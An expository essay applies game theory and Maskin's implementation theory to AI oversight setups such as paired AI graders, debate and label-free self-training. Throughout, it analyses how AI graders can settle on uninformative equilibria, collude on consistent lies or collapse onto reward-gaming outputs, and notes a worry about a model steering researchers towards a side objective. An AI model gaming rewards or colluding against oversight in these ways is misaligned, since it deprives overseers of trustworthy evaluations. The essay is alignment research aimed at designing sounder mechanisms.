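# Training setups where intended behavior is one equilibrium among several bad ones

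## Training as a game, and why one good equilibrium is not enough

Developers train AI systems largely by reward. The system produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In some setups, one system's score depends on what another system does. Two models may argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, or one model may write answers while another grades them. These setups are games in the sense used in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on the decisions of others. The usual argument for them is that honest or helpful behavior is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs the same.

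The argument leaves a gap because a game can have many equilibria, and proving something about one of them does not prove it about the others. Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to design voting rules and markets that work even if everyone acts in their own interest. Their work grew into implementation theory, which studies when a designer can write rules under which every equilibrium is acceptable.

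### Two graders paid to agree

Suppose a company has a model that answers questions and no time to check the answers by hand. It trains two AI graders, A and B, which each read an answer and approve or reject it without seeing the other's verdict. Nobody has an answer key, so the company gives each grader 1 point when the verdicts match and 0 when they differ. This seems reasonable because two competent graders reading the same answer should usually agree, and the truth is the obvious thing for them to agree on.

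Suppose 70 percent of the answers are correct and, for now, that each grader can tell correct answers from incorrect ones without error. A grader then has four fixed strategies: grade honestly, approve everything, reject everything, or invert the truth by approving exactly the incorrect answers. The table gives the average reward per answer as a single number, because both graders always earn the same amount.

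| | B honest | B approves all | B rejects all | B inverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A honest | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A approves all | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A rejects all | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A inverts | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

If B grades honestly, A gets a reward of 1 for grading honestly and at most 0.7 for doing anything else. The same holds with the roles swapped, so honest grading by both is an equilibrium. But if B approves everything, A gets 1 for approving everything and only 0.7 for grading honestly. Approving everything is therefore also an equilibrium, as is every other cell on the diagonal.

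Random grading can also be an equilibrium. If B tosses a coin over each incorrect answer, nothing A does with those answers earns more than one half on average, so A does no worse by tossing a coin too. For each kind of answer, correct or incorrect, the graders can both approve, both reject or both toss a coin. That makes nine equilibria, only one of which is intended. There are more if the graders can detect other features of the answers. For example, two graders that can both measure length could settle on approving every answer over 200 words.

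Real graders also make mistakes. If each grader independently misjudges one answer in ten, two honest graders agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because a grader with an honest partner earns 0.82 by being honest and only 0.66 from the best alternative, which is to approve everything. But two graders that both approve everything still earn 1, so the bad equilibrium now gives a higher reward than the good one.

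In what economists call peer scoring, a designer who lacks a true answer rewards a report by comparing it with other reports. A well-known weakness is that truth-telling is one equilibrium among many, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) puts it, and uninformative equilibria can yield rewards at least as high. Approving everything is the plainest example of an uninformative strategy, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) defines as one whose reports do not depend on what the player has observed.

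### The terms

The graders are the players. A strategy is a player's complete plan, here a verdict for every answer it might see, and its payoff is the reward it earns given the other player's strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against the other players' strategies. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. For example, two graders that decide every verdict by coin toss earn 0.5 each. Both would earn more if they switched to honest grading together, but neither gains by switching alone. The mechanism is the set of rules that determines what each player may do or report and what outcome and reward follow.

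A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do. Honest grading is not dominant in the agreement game, because a grader whose partner approves everything does better by approving everything too. It would be dominant if the company had an answer key and rewarded each grader for matching it, because the partner's grades would then not affect the reward. Bad behavior can also be dominant. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that each got the most reward by accepting the other's work unchecked, whatever the other decided. The problem in a game like that is a faulty reward rather than too many equilibria.

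Dominated strategies are the reverse. Suppose the company allows a third verdict, "abstain", and both graders earn 0 whenever either one abstains. Always abstaining is then weakly dominated by always approving, which is never worse and sometimes better. Mutual abstention is still a Nash equilibrium, because a grader whose partner abstains earns 0 whatever it does. If the company deducts a tenth of a point for each abstention, approving is always better, so abstaining becomes strictly dominated and that equilibrium disappears. Eliminating dominated strategies doesn't remove any of the four strategies in the table, because each is the only best response to itself and so none is dominated.

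In the grading game the players gain and lose together, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a zero-sum game, each player has the same expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium, a textbook result that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) applies to debates between AI systems. Players therefore cannot earn more in a bad equilibrium than in a good one, as they can in the noisy grading game. But the judge may still get truer answers in some equilibria than in others.

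In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other plays a best response to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in its description of a grant on the subject that the leader can be the designer of the game. In the grading game, this gives a remedy to a company that already has one trustworthy grader. The company freezes A at honest grading and trains only B, whose single best response is then honesty. But if A chooses its own commitment to maximize its reward in the noisy game, it commits to approving everything and gets a reward of 1 instead of 0.82.

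### Three training setups with this structure

In reward modeling, developers collect human judgments of a system's outputs, train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the system's reward. If the reward model stays fixed, the system faces an ordinary optimization problem. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the system's new outputs, the setup becomes a game, because the best behavior for each depends on what the other does.

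*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate. Two AI agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. This is meant to let a judge who could not have answered the question still pick the better answer.

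Self-play means training a model against copies of itself, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs. In self-play oversight, the copies check one another's work. One writes an answer, another criticizes or grades it, and the verdicts are used as the reward. The two graders are a simplified version of this setup.

### Partial and full implementation

Implementation theory has exact terms for what the graders' mechanism does and does not achieve. Let θ be the state of the world (here, whether the answer is correct), and let F(θ) be the set of outcomes the designer wants in that state. A solution concept is a rule for which strategies count as possible play; Nash equilibrium is one. Given a mechanism Γ and a solution concept S, write S(Γ, θ) for the set of outcomes that equilibrium play can produce in state θ.

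Partial implementation requires that, in every state θ, at least one outcome in S(Γ, θ) also lies in F(θ). *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) defines full implementation as S(Γ, θ) = F(θ) in every state. It also defines a weaker version, in which an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium outcome is desired, but not every desired outcome has to occur. Full implementation and this weaker version coincide when the designer wants exactly one outcome in each state, as with a grader that should approve correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Both then require that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium produces the desired outcome. Without the existence requirement, a game with no equilibrium would trivially satisfy the definition.

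The agreement game passes the partial test and fails the full one. For an incorrect answer the designer wants rejection, and equilibrium play can deliver either rejection or approval. The cause is easy to locate. Matching verdicts earn 1 and differing verdicts earn 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so any pair of verdicts that is an equilibrium for a correct answer is also one for an incorrect answer. Nothing in the rewards ties the verdict to the truth. (Eric Maskin's theorem on monotonicity turns a more general form of this observation into a condition that any rule must meet before a mechanism can fully implement it in Nash equilibrium.)

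The problem also arises without rewards for agreement. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a planner who asks three or more fully informed people to report the state of the world and ignores a single dissenter. Nobody can change the result alone, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, but also for everyone to tell the same lie. Much of mechanism design relies on the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only mechanisms that ask people for the truth and make truth-telling an equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom stress that truth-telling need not be the only equilibrium of such a mechanism.

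Full implementation also depends on the solution concept. If players never use weakly dominated strategies, the designer can ignore mutual abstention. But the designer does not choose how the players reason or learn, so a guarantee is only as credible as the evidence that the players behave as its solution concept assumes.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of these setups often conflate three claims: that a good equilibrium exists, that every equilibrium is good, and that training reaches a good one.

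To show that a good equilibrium exists, we check that no player can do better by changing strategy while all the others keep to their intended strategies. For the graders, this took one column of the table. The result matters because if the intended behavior were not an equilibrium, training would tend to push the systems away from it even if they started there. But it is also the easiest of the three to show, and by itself it does not rule out the graders approving everything forever.

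Showing that every equilibrium is good requires an argument that covers all strategies, including those no designer thought of. The argument should also cover approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, since training rarely lands exactly on a solution. Experiments can refute the claim by finding one bad equilibrium, but they cannot prove it. Some results show more than the existence of one good equilibrium without showing that all equilibria are good. For example, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that, for one peer-scoring method, honesty is an equilibrium and gives every participant at least as much reward as any other equilibrium does. This removes the temptation present in the noisy grading game, but the other equilibria remain.

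Whether training reaches a good equilibrium depends on the learning algorithm and its starting point as much as on the game. Evidence that it has reached one must show that training has settled. One test is to freeze one player and keep training the other; if the second player finds no better strategy, the pair is probably near an equilibrium. But graders that approve everything also pass this test. The evidence must therefore also show which equilibrium the systems are in, and that takes information from outside the game, such as a sample of answers that people have checked.

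Training can fail to reach any equilibrium even when all of them are good. Maskin and Sjostrom cite a 1986 result by Jordan that, in mechanisms that fully implement the outcomes of competitive markets, the equilibria are in general not stable when players adjust their strategies continuously. Training can also end well in a game with many bad equilibria if it starts in the right place. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of training with an agreement reward on a single problem. When exploration (any term that keeps the model's answers spread out) is weak, training almost always settles on whichever answer was most likely at the start, so the model becomes firmly right or firmly wrong depending on which way it first leaned.

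Debate researchers have treated these claims separately from the beginning. Irving and colleagues listed two separate hopes: that both agents try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria, and that self-play training can find approximate equilibria. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also argues for each separately. Jacob Pfau asked in a talk for a protocol in which any equilibrium is honest, plus empirical evidence that training has converged (*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*). This standard is demanding, and it seems the right one for judging the other setups.

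### Several equilibria, or several optima of one learner

A single learner can face a reward that several policies maximize equally well, and training may produce a different one from the one the designer wants. This looks much like the problem of multiple equilibria, but it is a different problem because no other player is involved.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. For each problem the model produced 32 solutions, and a solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. A model can earn the maximum reward by solving every problem correctly every time, but also by giving the same answer to every problem. At first the method worked well, and on two of three training sets it rivaled training on the correct answers.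 On the third, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy on held-out tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the self-assigned reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw a similar collapse in a general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, after about 500 steps of temporary gains. Models with extra mathematical pretraining improved under the same reward. As *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges, it is still unclear when training without labels works, so the existence of a degenerate optimum does not mean that every run will end there.

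Separately trained graders can get stuck in bad behavior because each is doing its best given the other, even when both would earn more at another equilibrium. A single learner at one of several optima can keep behaving badly for a different reason, which is that no other policy would earn more reward, including the wanted one. Pfau also worries that where many outputs earn the same high reward, a model could use the freedom to pursue a side objective, for example by steering researchers away from a promising direction while each response looks reasonable.

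If the company uses one network for both graders, each training step changes both players at once, and the best policy is the one that agrees most with itself. In the noisy game, that means approving everything or rejecting everything, which earns 1 point per answer, compared with 0.82 for honest grading. Honest grading is then an equilibrium between two players but only a local optimum for one learner playing both parts, because small changes to the policy lower its reward while a large enough change raises it.

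### An active research question

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, includes this kind of problem in its funding program, the Alignment Project. The program's agenda for economists and game theorists, published in August 2025 as UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), calls for incentives and mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to "desirable equilibria". The current version, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, contains several questions directly relevant to the two graders. One is what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal, how varied and stable the resulting equilibria are, and whether a mechanism could improve disclosure. Another is which solution concepts suit interactions between AI systems, which may be able to share code or reasoning and so make commitments that people cannot. A third is what "independent"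 has to mean when a safety protocol relies on independent models. Two graders built from the same base model may share blind spots and habits, either of which would help them agree on something other than the truth.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the program drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and has total funding of £27 million. Applications are now closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. In a first paper from it, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend the revelation principle to AI agents whose goals and abilities the designer does not know. They show that if some mechanism can achieve an outcome in equilibrium, a mechanism that asks the agents to report honestly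 and follow instructions also has an equilibrium that achieves it. This is a partial implementation result. They acknowledge the graders' problem, noting that agents under a penalty for disagreement "might simply choose the same fixed action". For one stylized case, with two agents whose biases are linked in a way the designer knows, they construct rewards that leave a single equilibrium close to the desired actions. They call robust full implementation important and leave it for future work.

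## When every equilibrium can be made good: Maskin's theorem

Full implementation is best understood when all the players know the state but the designer does not. An example shows what goes wrong when the designer asks every player to report the state and ignores a lone report that disagrees with the rest.

Suppose three engineers, Ana, Ben and Cara, know whether a product passed its safety tests. Their manager doesn't know, but has to decide whether to release the product or delay it. The manager wants to release it if it passed and delay it if it failed. Ana wants to release it either way, Cara wants to delay it either way, and Ben wants the same as the manager. Each engineer reports the results as "good" or "bad", and the manager goes with the majority.

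Honest reports are an equilibrium because no engineer can change the result alone. If all three instead report "good" after bad tests, the manager releases the product. Ben and Cara would both prefer a delay, but neither can cause one alone, so the unanimous lie is also an equilibrium. Adding engineers would not help, because in a group of 101, it would take 51 people acting together to overturn a unanimous report.

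Making honesty a dominant strategy does not remove the problem either. Suppose the manager stops asking about the tests and holds a vote between release and delay. A vote either decides the result or makes no difference, so voting for one's preferred option is a dominant strategy. Everyone voting for release after bad tests is still a Nash equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states more generally that a mechanism with truth-telling as a dominant strategy may also have untruthful Nash equilibria with a different outcome. Secure implementation is the substantially stronger requirement that a mechanism work under both solution concepts at once.

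The revelation principle leaves this gap open because it can remove messages that would have given a player a way out of a bad equilibrium. It takes any mechanism and one chosen equilibrium, and builds a new mechanism in which the players report what they know and the designer carries out their old strategies for them. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium with the same outcome, but the new mechanism keeps only the messages that players sent in the chosen equilibrium. To get full implementation, a designer may therefore have to let players send messages beyond reports of what they know. Ben, for instance, needs a way to object to a false report, and objecting must be worthwhile for him only when the report is false.

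### States, outcomes and messages

The formal problem has a set A of possible outcomes, a set Θ of states and n players. Player i gets payoff uᵢ(a, θ) from outcome a in state θ. F(θ) is again the set of outcomes the designer wants in state θ, and economists call F a social choice rule. A mechanism consists of a set of messages for each player and a function h that turns the messages m = (m₁, …, mₙ) into an outcome h(m). The players know θ and send their messages at the same time. The solution concept is Nash equilibrium.

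The function h does not depend on the state θ, because the designer cannot observe θ. The state therefore affects play only through the players' preferences.

### Monotonicity

For each player i, let Lᵢ(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that i finds no better than a in state θ:

Lᵢ(a, θ) = {b : uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ)}

Economists call this the lower contour set of a. The rule F satisfies Maskin monotonicity if, for all states θ and θ′, whenever a is in F(θ) and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i, a is also in F(θ′). In words, if the designer wants an outcome in one state, and that outcome does not drop in any player's ranking when the state changes, the designer must still want it.

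The table gives each engineer's lower contour set for release.

| | No better than release, after good tests | No better than release, after bad tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | release, delay | release, delay |
| Ben | release, delay | release |
| Cara | release | release |

When the tests go badly, "delay" drops out of Ben's set. Release has fallen in his ranking, so monotonicity allows the manager to stop wanting release. When the tests go well, delay falls in Ben's ranking, so the manager may stop wanting delay. The manager's rule is therefore monotonic.

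The economist Eric Maskin showed in a 1977 working paper that only monotonic rules can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof. Suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and take an outcome a in F(θ). Some equilibrium m produces a in state θ. Since m is an equilibrium, every outcome that player i could bring about by changing its own message lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). Now let the state change to θ′, and suppose a falls in no player's ranking. Player i can reach the same outcomes as before, because h does not depend on the state, and i still finds none of them better than a. So m is also an equilibrium in θ′ and still produces a. Full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome in θ′ to be in F(θ′), so a must be in F(θ′).

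The proof makes no assumption about what the messages are. No cleverer questionnaire can get around it.

Maskin (2007), in his Nobel Prize lecture *Mechanism Design*, gives an example of a rule that no mechanism can implement. An energy authority must choose one source of power for Alice and Bob. In the first state, Alice's ranking is gas, oil, coal, nuclear, and Bob's is nuclear, oil, coal, gas. In the second state, Bob's ranking is the same, and Alice's differs only in that coal and nuclear have swapped places. The authority wants oil in the first state and nuclear in the second. But both of them rank oil as high in the second state as in the first. Gas is the only source Alice prefers to oil in either state, so if she would change her message to get gas in the second state, she would also have done so in the first. If oil is an equilibrium outcome in the first state, it is therefore also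 one in the second, where the authority wants nuclear.

For rules that pick a single outcome in each state, *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) states monotonicity in a form that is easier to use. Whenever a false report of the state would lead to the wrong outcome, there must be a player, the "whistle-blower", who strictly prefers some other outcome, the "test allocation", to the reported state's outcome, but who would not strictly prefer the test allocation if the report were true. When the tests are bad but everyone reports good ones, Ben is the whistle-blower and delay is the test allocation.

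With more than two options, monotonicity can be very demanding. Maskin and Sjostrom consider rules that always pick exactly one option from a finite list, where players may have any strict ranking of the options and at least three options are each picked in some state. The only such rules that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium are dictatorial, meaning that they always pick one particular player's favorite among the options the rule can select. This excludes plurality voting and the Borda count (which awards points by rank). Monotonicity is less restrictive for rules that accept several outcomes in a state. With three or more players, for example, a mechanism can implement the rule that accepts an outcome unless some alternative would be better for everyone.

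### Maskin's canonical mechanism

Monotonicity guarantees that somebody would want to object to a false report. The mechanism that Maskin constructed gives that player the means to do it. Each of three or more players announces an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to n. Call an announced outcome and state *coherent* if the designer wants that outcome in that state. In the engineers' case, the coherent pairs are "release, good tests" and "delay, bad tests". The rules, in essentially the form that Maskin and Sjostrom give, are:

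1. Consensus: if all the players announce the same coherent pair (a, θ), the outcome is a.
2. One dissenter: if all the players but one announce the same coherent pair (a, θ), and player j announces a different pair, j gets the outcome it named as long as that outcome is in Lⱼ(a, θ). If it is not, the outcome is a.
3. All other cases: add up the players' numbers and divide by n. The remainder picks out a player (a remainder of 0 means player n), and the outcome is whatever that player named.

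Suppose the tests went badly and all three engineers announce "release, good tests". Ben can dissent and name delay. Rule 2 grants his request if he would find delay no better than release had the tests gone well. That condition holds, so the product is delayed. Ben gains from dissenting, so the unanimous lie is no longer an equilibrium.

Cara would also like a delay but can't get one by objecting. Cara prefers delay even after good tests, so delay is outside Cara's lower contour set and rule 2 leaves the outcome at release. This restriction is needed because Cara would make the same objection whether the report was true or false. The objection therefore carries no information, and if it could change the outcome, Cara could also overturn a truthful report of good tests.

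Everyone truthfully announcing "delay, bad tests" is an equilibrium. Ben and Cara already have what they want. Ana can dissent and ask for a release, but the request fails under rule 2 because Ana prefers release to delay in the announced state.

That leaves equilibria without a consensus. Suppose two engineers agree on a coherent pair and the third dissents. Either of the two can trigger rule 3 by announcing a third pair. Under rule 3, engineers who know the others' numbers can choose their own so that the remainder points to themselves. Each of the two can therefore get their favorite outcome, so this is an equilibrium only if both already have it. After bad tests, only Ben and Cara share a favorite, and it is delay, which is what the manager wants. If the announcements already fall under rule 3, each of the three can get their favorite, so an equilibrium would require all three to share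 one, and Ana and Cara never do.

Outside this example, the designer needs to know that any outcome nearly everyone ranks first is also one the designer wants. A condition called *no veto power* guarantees this by requiring the rule to count an outcome as desired if at least n − 1 players rank it first. Monotonicity deals with false consensus, while no veto power ensures that any equilibria remaining under rules 2 and 3 give desired outcomes. The main result of *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999), the published version of the 1977 paper, is that any rule with both properties can be fully implemented if there are at least three players. The 1977 version lacked a complete proof of this half of the theorem, and several economists supplied rigorous ones in the 1980s.

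A manager who knew the engineers this well could simply let Ben decide. The canonical mechanism is meant for harder cases, where no such shortcut exists, and it uses the same three rules however many states and outcomes there are. Maskin and Sjostrom show that majority rule between two options satisfies both conditions when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent.

No veto power is often a mild condition. When the outcome is a division of goods, two people who each want the largest share can't have the same favorite, so the condition holds automatically with three or more players. It is also not necessary for full implementation. For example, a rule that accepts every outcome that all the players like at least as much as the status quo gives each player a veto, yet a mechanism can fully implement it with three or more players. When no veto power fails, the designer may have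 to change rule 2 so that a dissenter cannot obtain outcomes that would create new bad equilibria.

### Why two players are harder

Rule 2 requires the mechanism to identify the dissenter. This is easy when two players agree and a third does not, but if there are only two players and they disagree, either might be the liar.

Maskin's lecture also contains a two-player case that works. The authority again chooses Alice and Bob's energy source, and the rankings in the first state are the same as before. In the second state Alice's ranking is now nuclear, gas, coal, oil, and Bob's is oil, gas, coal, nuclear. The authority wants oil in the first state and gas in the second. It lets Alice choose a row and Bob a column:

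| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In the first state the only equilibrium is top and left, which gives oil, and in the second it is bottom and right, which gives gas. The outcomes in the other two cells deter deviations. If the authority sees top and right, either Bob has deviated in the first state or Alice has deviated in the second. The authority can't tell which, but coal leaves the deviator worse off in both cases, because Bob likes coal less than oil in the first state and Alice likes it less than gas in the second. Nuclear power deters deviations to bottom and left in the same way.

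Two-player mechanisms always need outcomes like these. Suppose the designer wants a in state θ and a′ in state θ′. When player 1 behaves as if the state were θ and player 2 as if it were θ′, the mechanism must produce some outcome b. Player 1 must find b no better than a′ in state θ′, and player 2 must find it no better than a in state θ. Otherwise one of them would gain by leaving the intended equilibrium. A suitable b is easy to find if the designer can take something away from both players, and much harder if every available outcome is one that somebody likes.

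Maskin and Sjostrom state that if two players may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and the rule never picks an outcome when another would be better for both, then only a dictatorial rule can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), a paper on bargaining, says that "two-person implementation is hard" and cites a 2007 result by Vartiainen that no bargaining solution that is both efficient and symmetric between the parties can be Nash implemented. These results matter for AI training because it usually involves two players, as in debate or a pair of graders.

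### Contests that nobody expects to be played

Rule 3 is the part of the canonical mechanism that economists like least. It adds up numbers and takes a remainder, which is called a modulo game. In a related device, the integer game, each player names any positive whole number and the highest one wins. Both games are unrelated to the product, the tests or what anybody knows. Mechanisms include them because a player who dislikes the current outcome can always win by picking a different number, so no disagreement can be an equilibrium.

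We can't predict what players will do just from knowing that a game has no equilibrium. In an integer game between two players who want different things, whoever is losing should always name a higher number, so no choice of numbers is stable and the theory rules the situation out. But real players would still do something, and the designer might not like the result. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, call such devices unappealing and note that general proofs that monotonicity is sufficient have relied on them. Maskin and Sjostrom write that the mechanisms in this literature are meant to show which rules can be implemented at all, not to be realistic, and that in applications one would look for something much simpler.

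Mixed strategies, in which players choose their messages at random, are a more concrete problem. The argument about rule 3 assumed that a player knows the others' numbers and can respond to them, which isn't possible if the others choose at random. Suppose that after bad tests Ana announces "release, bad tests", while Ben and Cara both announce "delay, good tests". None of these pairs is coherent, so rule 3 applies, and it still applies if any one of them announces something else. Suppose also that each engineer picks 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The remainder is then equally likely to point to each of them, whatever number any one of them chooses. All three are already naming their favorite outcome, so nobody can gain by changing their message. This is therefore an equilibrium, and one time in three the manager releases a product that failed its tests.

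Much of the literature sets this problem aside. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, explicitly limits his survey to non-random messages, and Maskin and Sjostrom observe that most authors check only equilibria of that kind. They also describe Maskin's fix, in which each player may name an arbitrarily large number and also states, for every pair the others might agree on, which outcome it would want if it alone disagreed. All the mixed equilibria then have desired outcomes too. But the fix replaces the modulo game with an integer game, which brings back the first objection. For AI systems, ignoring mixed strategies would be risky because language models normally sample their outputs at random.

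For two people dividing a stock of goods, Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism that doesn't need a contest. Each person proposes a division and reports both people's preferences. If the two messages are identical and the proposed division is one the designer wants for those preferences, each person gets the proposed share. If they disagree only about what one of them likes, that person gets the share they ask for, provided that, by the other's report, it is no better for them than the share the other proposed for them. In every other case of disagreement, both get nothing. The mechanism implements any monotonic rule that always gives each person something. It works because the designer can threaten to give both people nothing, and because what each person likes depends on the state.

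### Players who want the same thing in every state

The company that paid two graders for agreement could also threaten both of them with a reward of 0 for a mismatch, so neither wanted to deviate alone from an honest equilibrium. But the agreement game has no player like Ben, who gains from objecting to a false report but not from objecting to a true one. Could a better reward formula create such a player?

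Kartik and colleagues give the general answer in an example with two players and two states. Player i's payoff is vᵢ(a) − tᵢ, where a is the outcome and tᵢ is a payment that the mechanism may demand from player i. The state θ doesn't appear in this expression, so each player's preferences are the same in both states. If the designer wants different outcomes in the two states, full implementation is then impossible under virtually any solution concept. The mechanism's rules don't depend on the state either, so the players face the same game in both states, and a solution concept gives the same set of outcomes for both.

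The result also follows from monotonicity. If no preference changes with the state, every lower contour set stays the same, so if the designer wants an outcome in one state, they must want it in all of them. But the direct argument is more general, because it isn't limited to Nash equilibrium. Changing the solution concept helps only if the states differ in some way that the new concept depends on.

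Kartik and colleagues mention a court that decides how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. The court wants the payment to depend on the damage, but the plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less, whatever the damage was. If both know the truth and the court can only ask them, no system of questions and fines can guarantee the right payment in every equilibrium unless the parties care about something besides money. Kartik and colleagues go on to show that even a slight preference for telling the truth can be enough.

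They write about people, not AI, so applying the result to graders is an inference, though a direct one. For a grader trained only to get reward, more reward is better whether the answer it grades is right or wrong. If the company computes the reward from the graders' reports alone, and all the graders know whether the answer is right, they play the same game in both cases. Such rewards can't separate the truth from a consistent lie, even with a more complicated formula or a larger panel of graders.

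The dishonest equilibria can be counted. Suppose the graders report one of k possible states, and unanimous truth-telling is an equilibrium in each. Then "everyone reports s" is an equilibrium when the state is s, and because the game is the same in every state, it is an equilibrium in the others too. Any rule that assigns one report to each true state is therefore an equilibrium if all the graders follow it. There are kᵏ such rules, and only one is honest. With k = 2, they are the four equilibria on the diagonal of the two graders' table. With a five-point quality scale, there are 5⁵ = 3,125.

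The company also can't make the honest equilibrium pay more than all the others. Some unanimous report pays at least as much as any other, so graders who always give that report earn at least as much as honest graders. Scoring many answers together doesn't help if the graders know the truth about all of them. The state is then the full list of which answers are right and which are wrong, and the graders can agree on one fixed list of verdicts and submit it every time.

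Graders that start out honest may still stay honest, but the reward formula would not be what singled honesty out.

The argument assumes that rewards depend only on reports and that all the graders know the state. A company can change either condition, and outside checks change the first. Suppose the company verifies one answer in twenty, chosen at random after the graders have reported, and awards B points for a correct verdict on it. On the other answers it awards 1 point for agreement, as before. If a grader sees a wrong answer and expects its partner to approve it, approving earns 0.95 points on average and rejecting earns 0.05 × B, so rejecting is better once B is more than 19. Honest grading is then a dominant strategy, because its advantage is even larger when the partner also grades honestly. The checks work because they make the same verdict worth different amounts for right and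 wrong answers.

The second premise fails when each grader has its own imperfect evidence about the answer. A grader's evidence then affects what it expects the others to report, and therefore which verdict it expects to earn the most reward, even if reward is its only objective. The counterpart of Maskin's theorem for this case requires truth-telling to be an equilibrium and the rule to satisfy a version of monotonicity adapted to private information.

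## Removing bad equilibria by ruling out dominated moves

Maskin's theorem is restrictive partly because Nash equilibrium assumes so little about the players. A player's strategy only has to be a best response to what the others actually do, so it can be one that would be a mistake if anyone did something else. If the designer can rely on players to avoid such strategies, some bad equilibria disappear, and mechanisms can fully implement many rules that are not monotonic. But this requires the designer to be right about how players behave, and both theory and experiments show that such assumptions can easily be wrong.

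### Equilibria without weakly dominated strategies

An undominated Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, borrow an example from Jackson and Srivastava that shows what this extra requirement can do. The example has two players, two states and three outcomes.

A town planner has to decide whether a plot of land stays a park, becomes a car park or gets a café. Rita always prefers the café to the park and the park to the car park. Sam always likes the park best. If his office is moving out of town, he will have to drive, so his second choice is the car park. If the office is staying, his second choice is the café. Rita and Sam both know whether the office is moving, but the planner doesn't. The planner wants the park if the office is moving and the café if it is staying.

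No mechanism can fully implement this rule in Nash equilibrium. The park falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes from moving to staying, so monotonicity would require the planner to go on wanting it. But suppose the planner lets Rita choose a row and Sam a column:

| | Sam: left | Sam: right |
|---|---|---|
| Rita: top | park | park |
| Rita: bottom | car park | café |

If the office is moving, the only equilibrium outcome is the park. If it is staying, bottom and right is an equilibrium and gives the café, as the planner wants, but top and left is also an equilibrium and gives the park. Rita stays with the top row because switching to the bottom would give a car park, and Sam can't change the outcome by switching columns.

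However, left is weakly dominated for Sam in this state. If Rita chooses top, both columns give the park, and if she chooses bottom, right gives him a café instead of a car park. If Sam never uses weakly dominated strategies, he chooses right and Rita responds with bottom, which eliminates the bad equilibrium.

Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava proved in 1991 that this method works for almost any rule. Maskin and Sjostrom's version of the theorem assumes at least three players and a rule that satisfies no veto power. It replaces monotonicity with a much weaker condition. Whenever an outcome stops being desired, some player must have changed their ranking of some pair of outcomes, but the designer need not want either outcome in that pair. Sam's ranking of the car park and the café is an example, since the planner never wants a car park.

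Some preference still has to change with the state. Graders who want as much reward as possible, whatever the truth, don't meet even this condition.

### Chains of dominated strategies

In the mechanism behind the general theorem, each player submits a main report of everybody's preferences, a separate statement of their own, and some whole numbers. In some cases where the reports disagree, the mechanism chooses between two outcomes on one player's behalf. It uses that player's separate statement if they named a high enough number, and their main report otherwise. A lie in the separate statement can only hurt the player who tells it, so that statement will be true. A player who lies in the main report therefore has an odd incentive to name a higher number, because this makes the mechanism more likely to use the separate statement.

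Every lie in the main report is weakly dominated by the same lie with a higher number, which is dominated by the same lie with a still higher number, and so on without end. The solution concept therefore excludes all the lies, even though these comparisons only give a liar a reason to name a higher number, not to stop lying.

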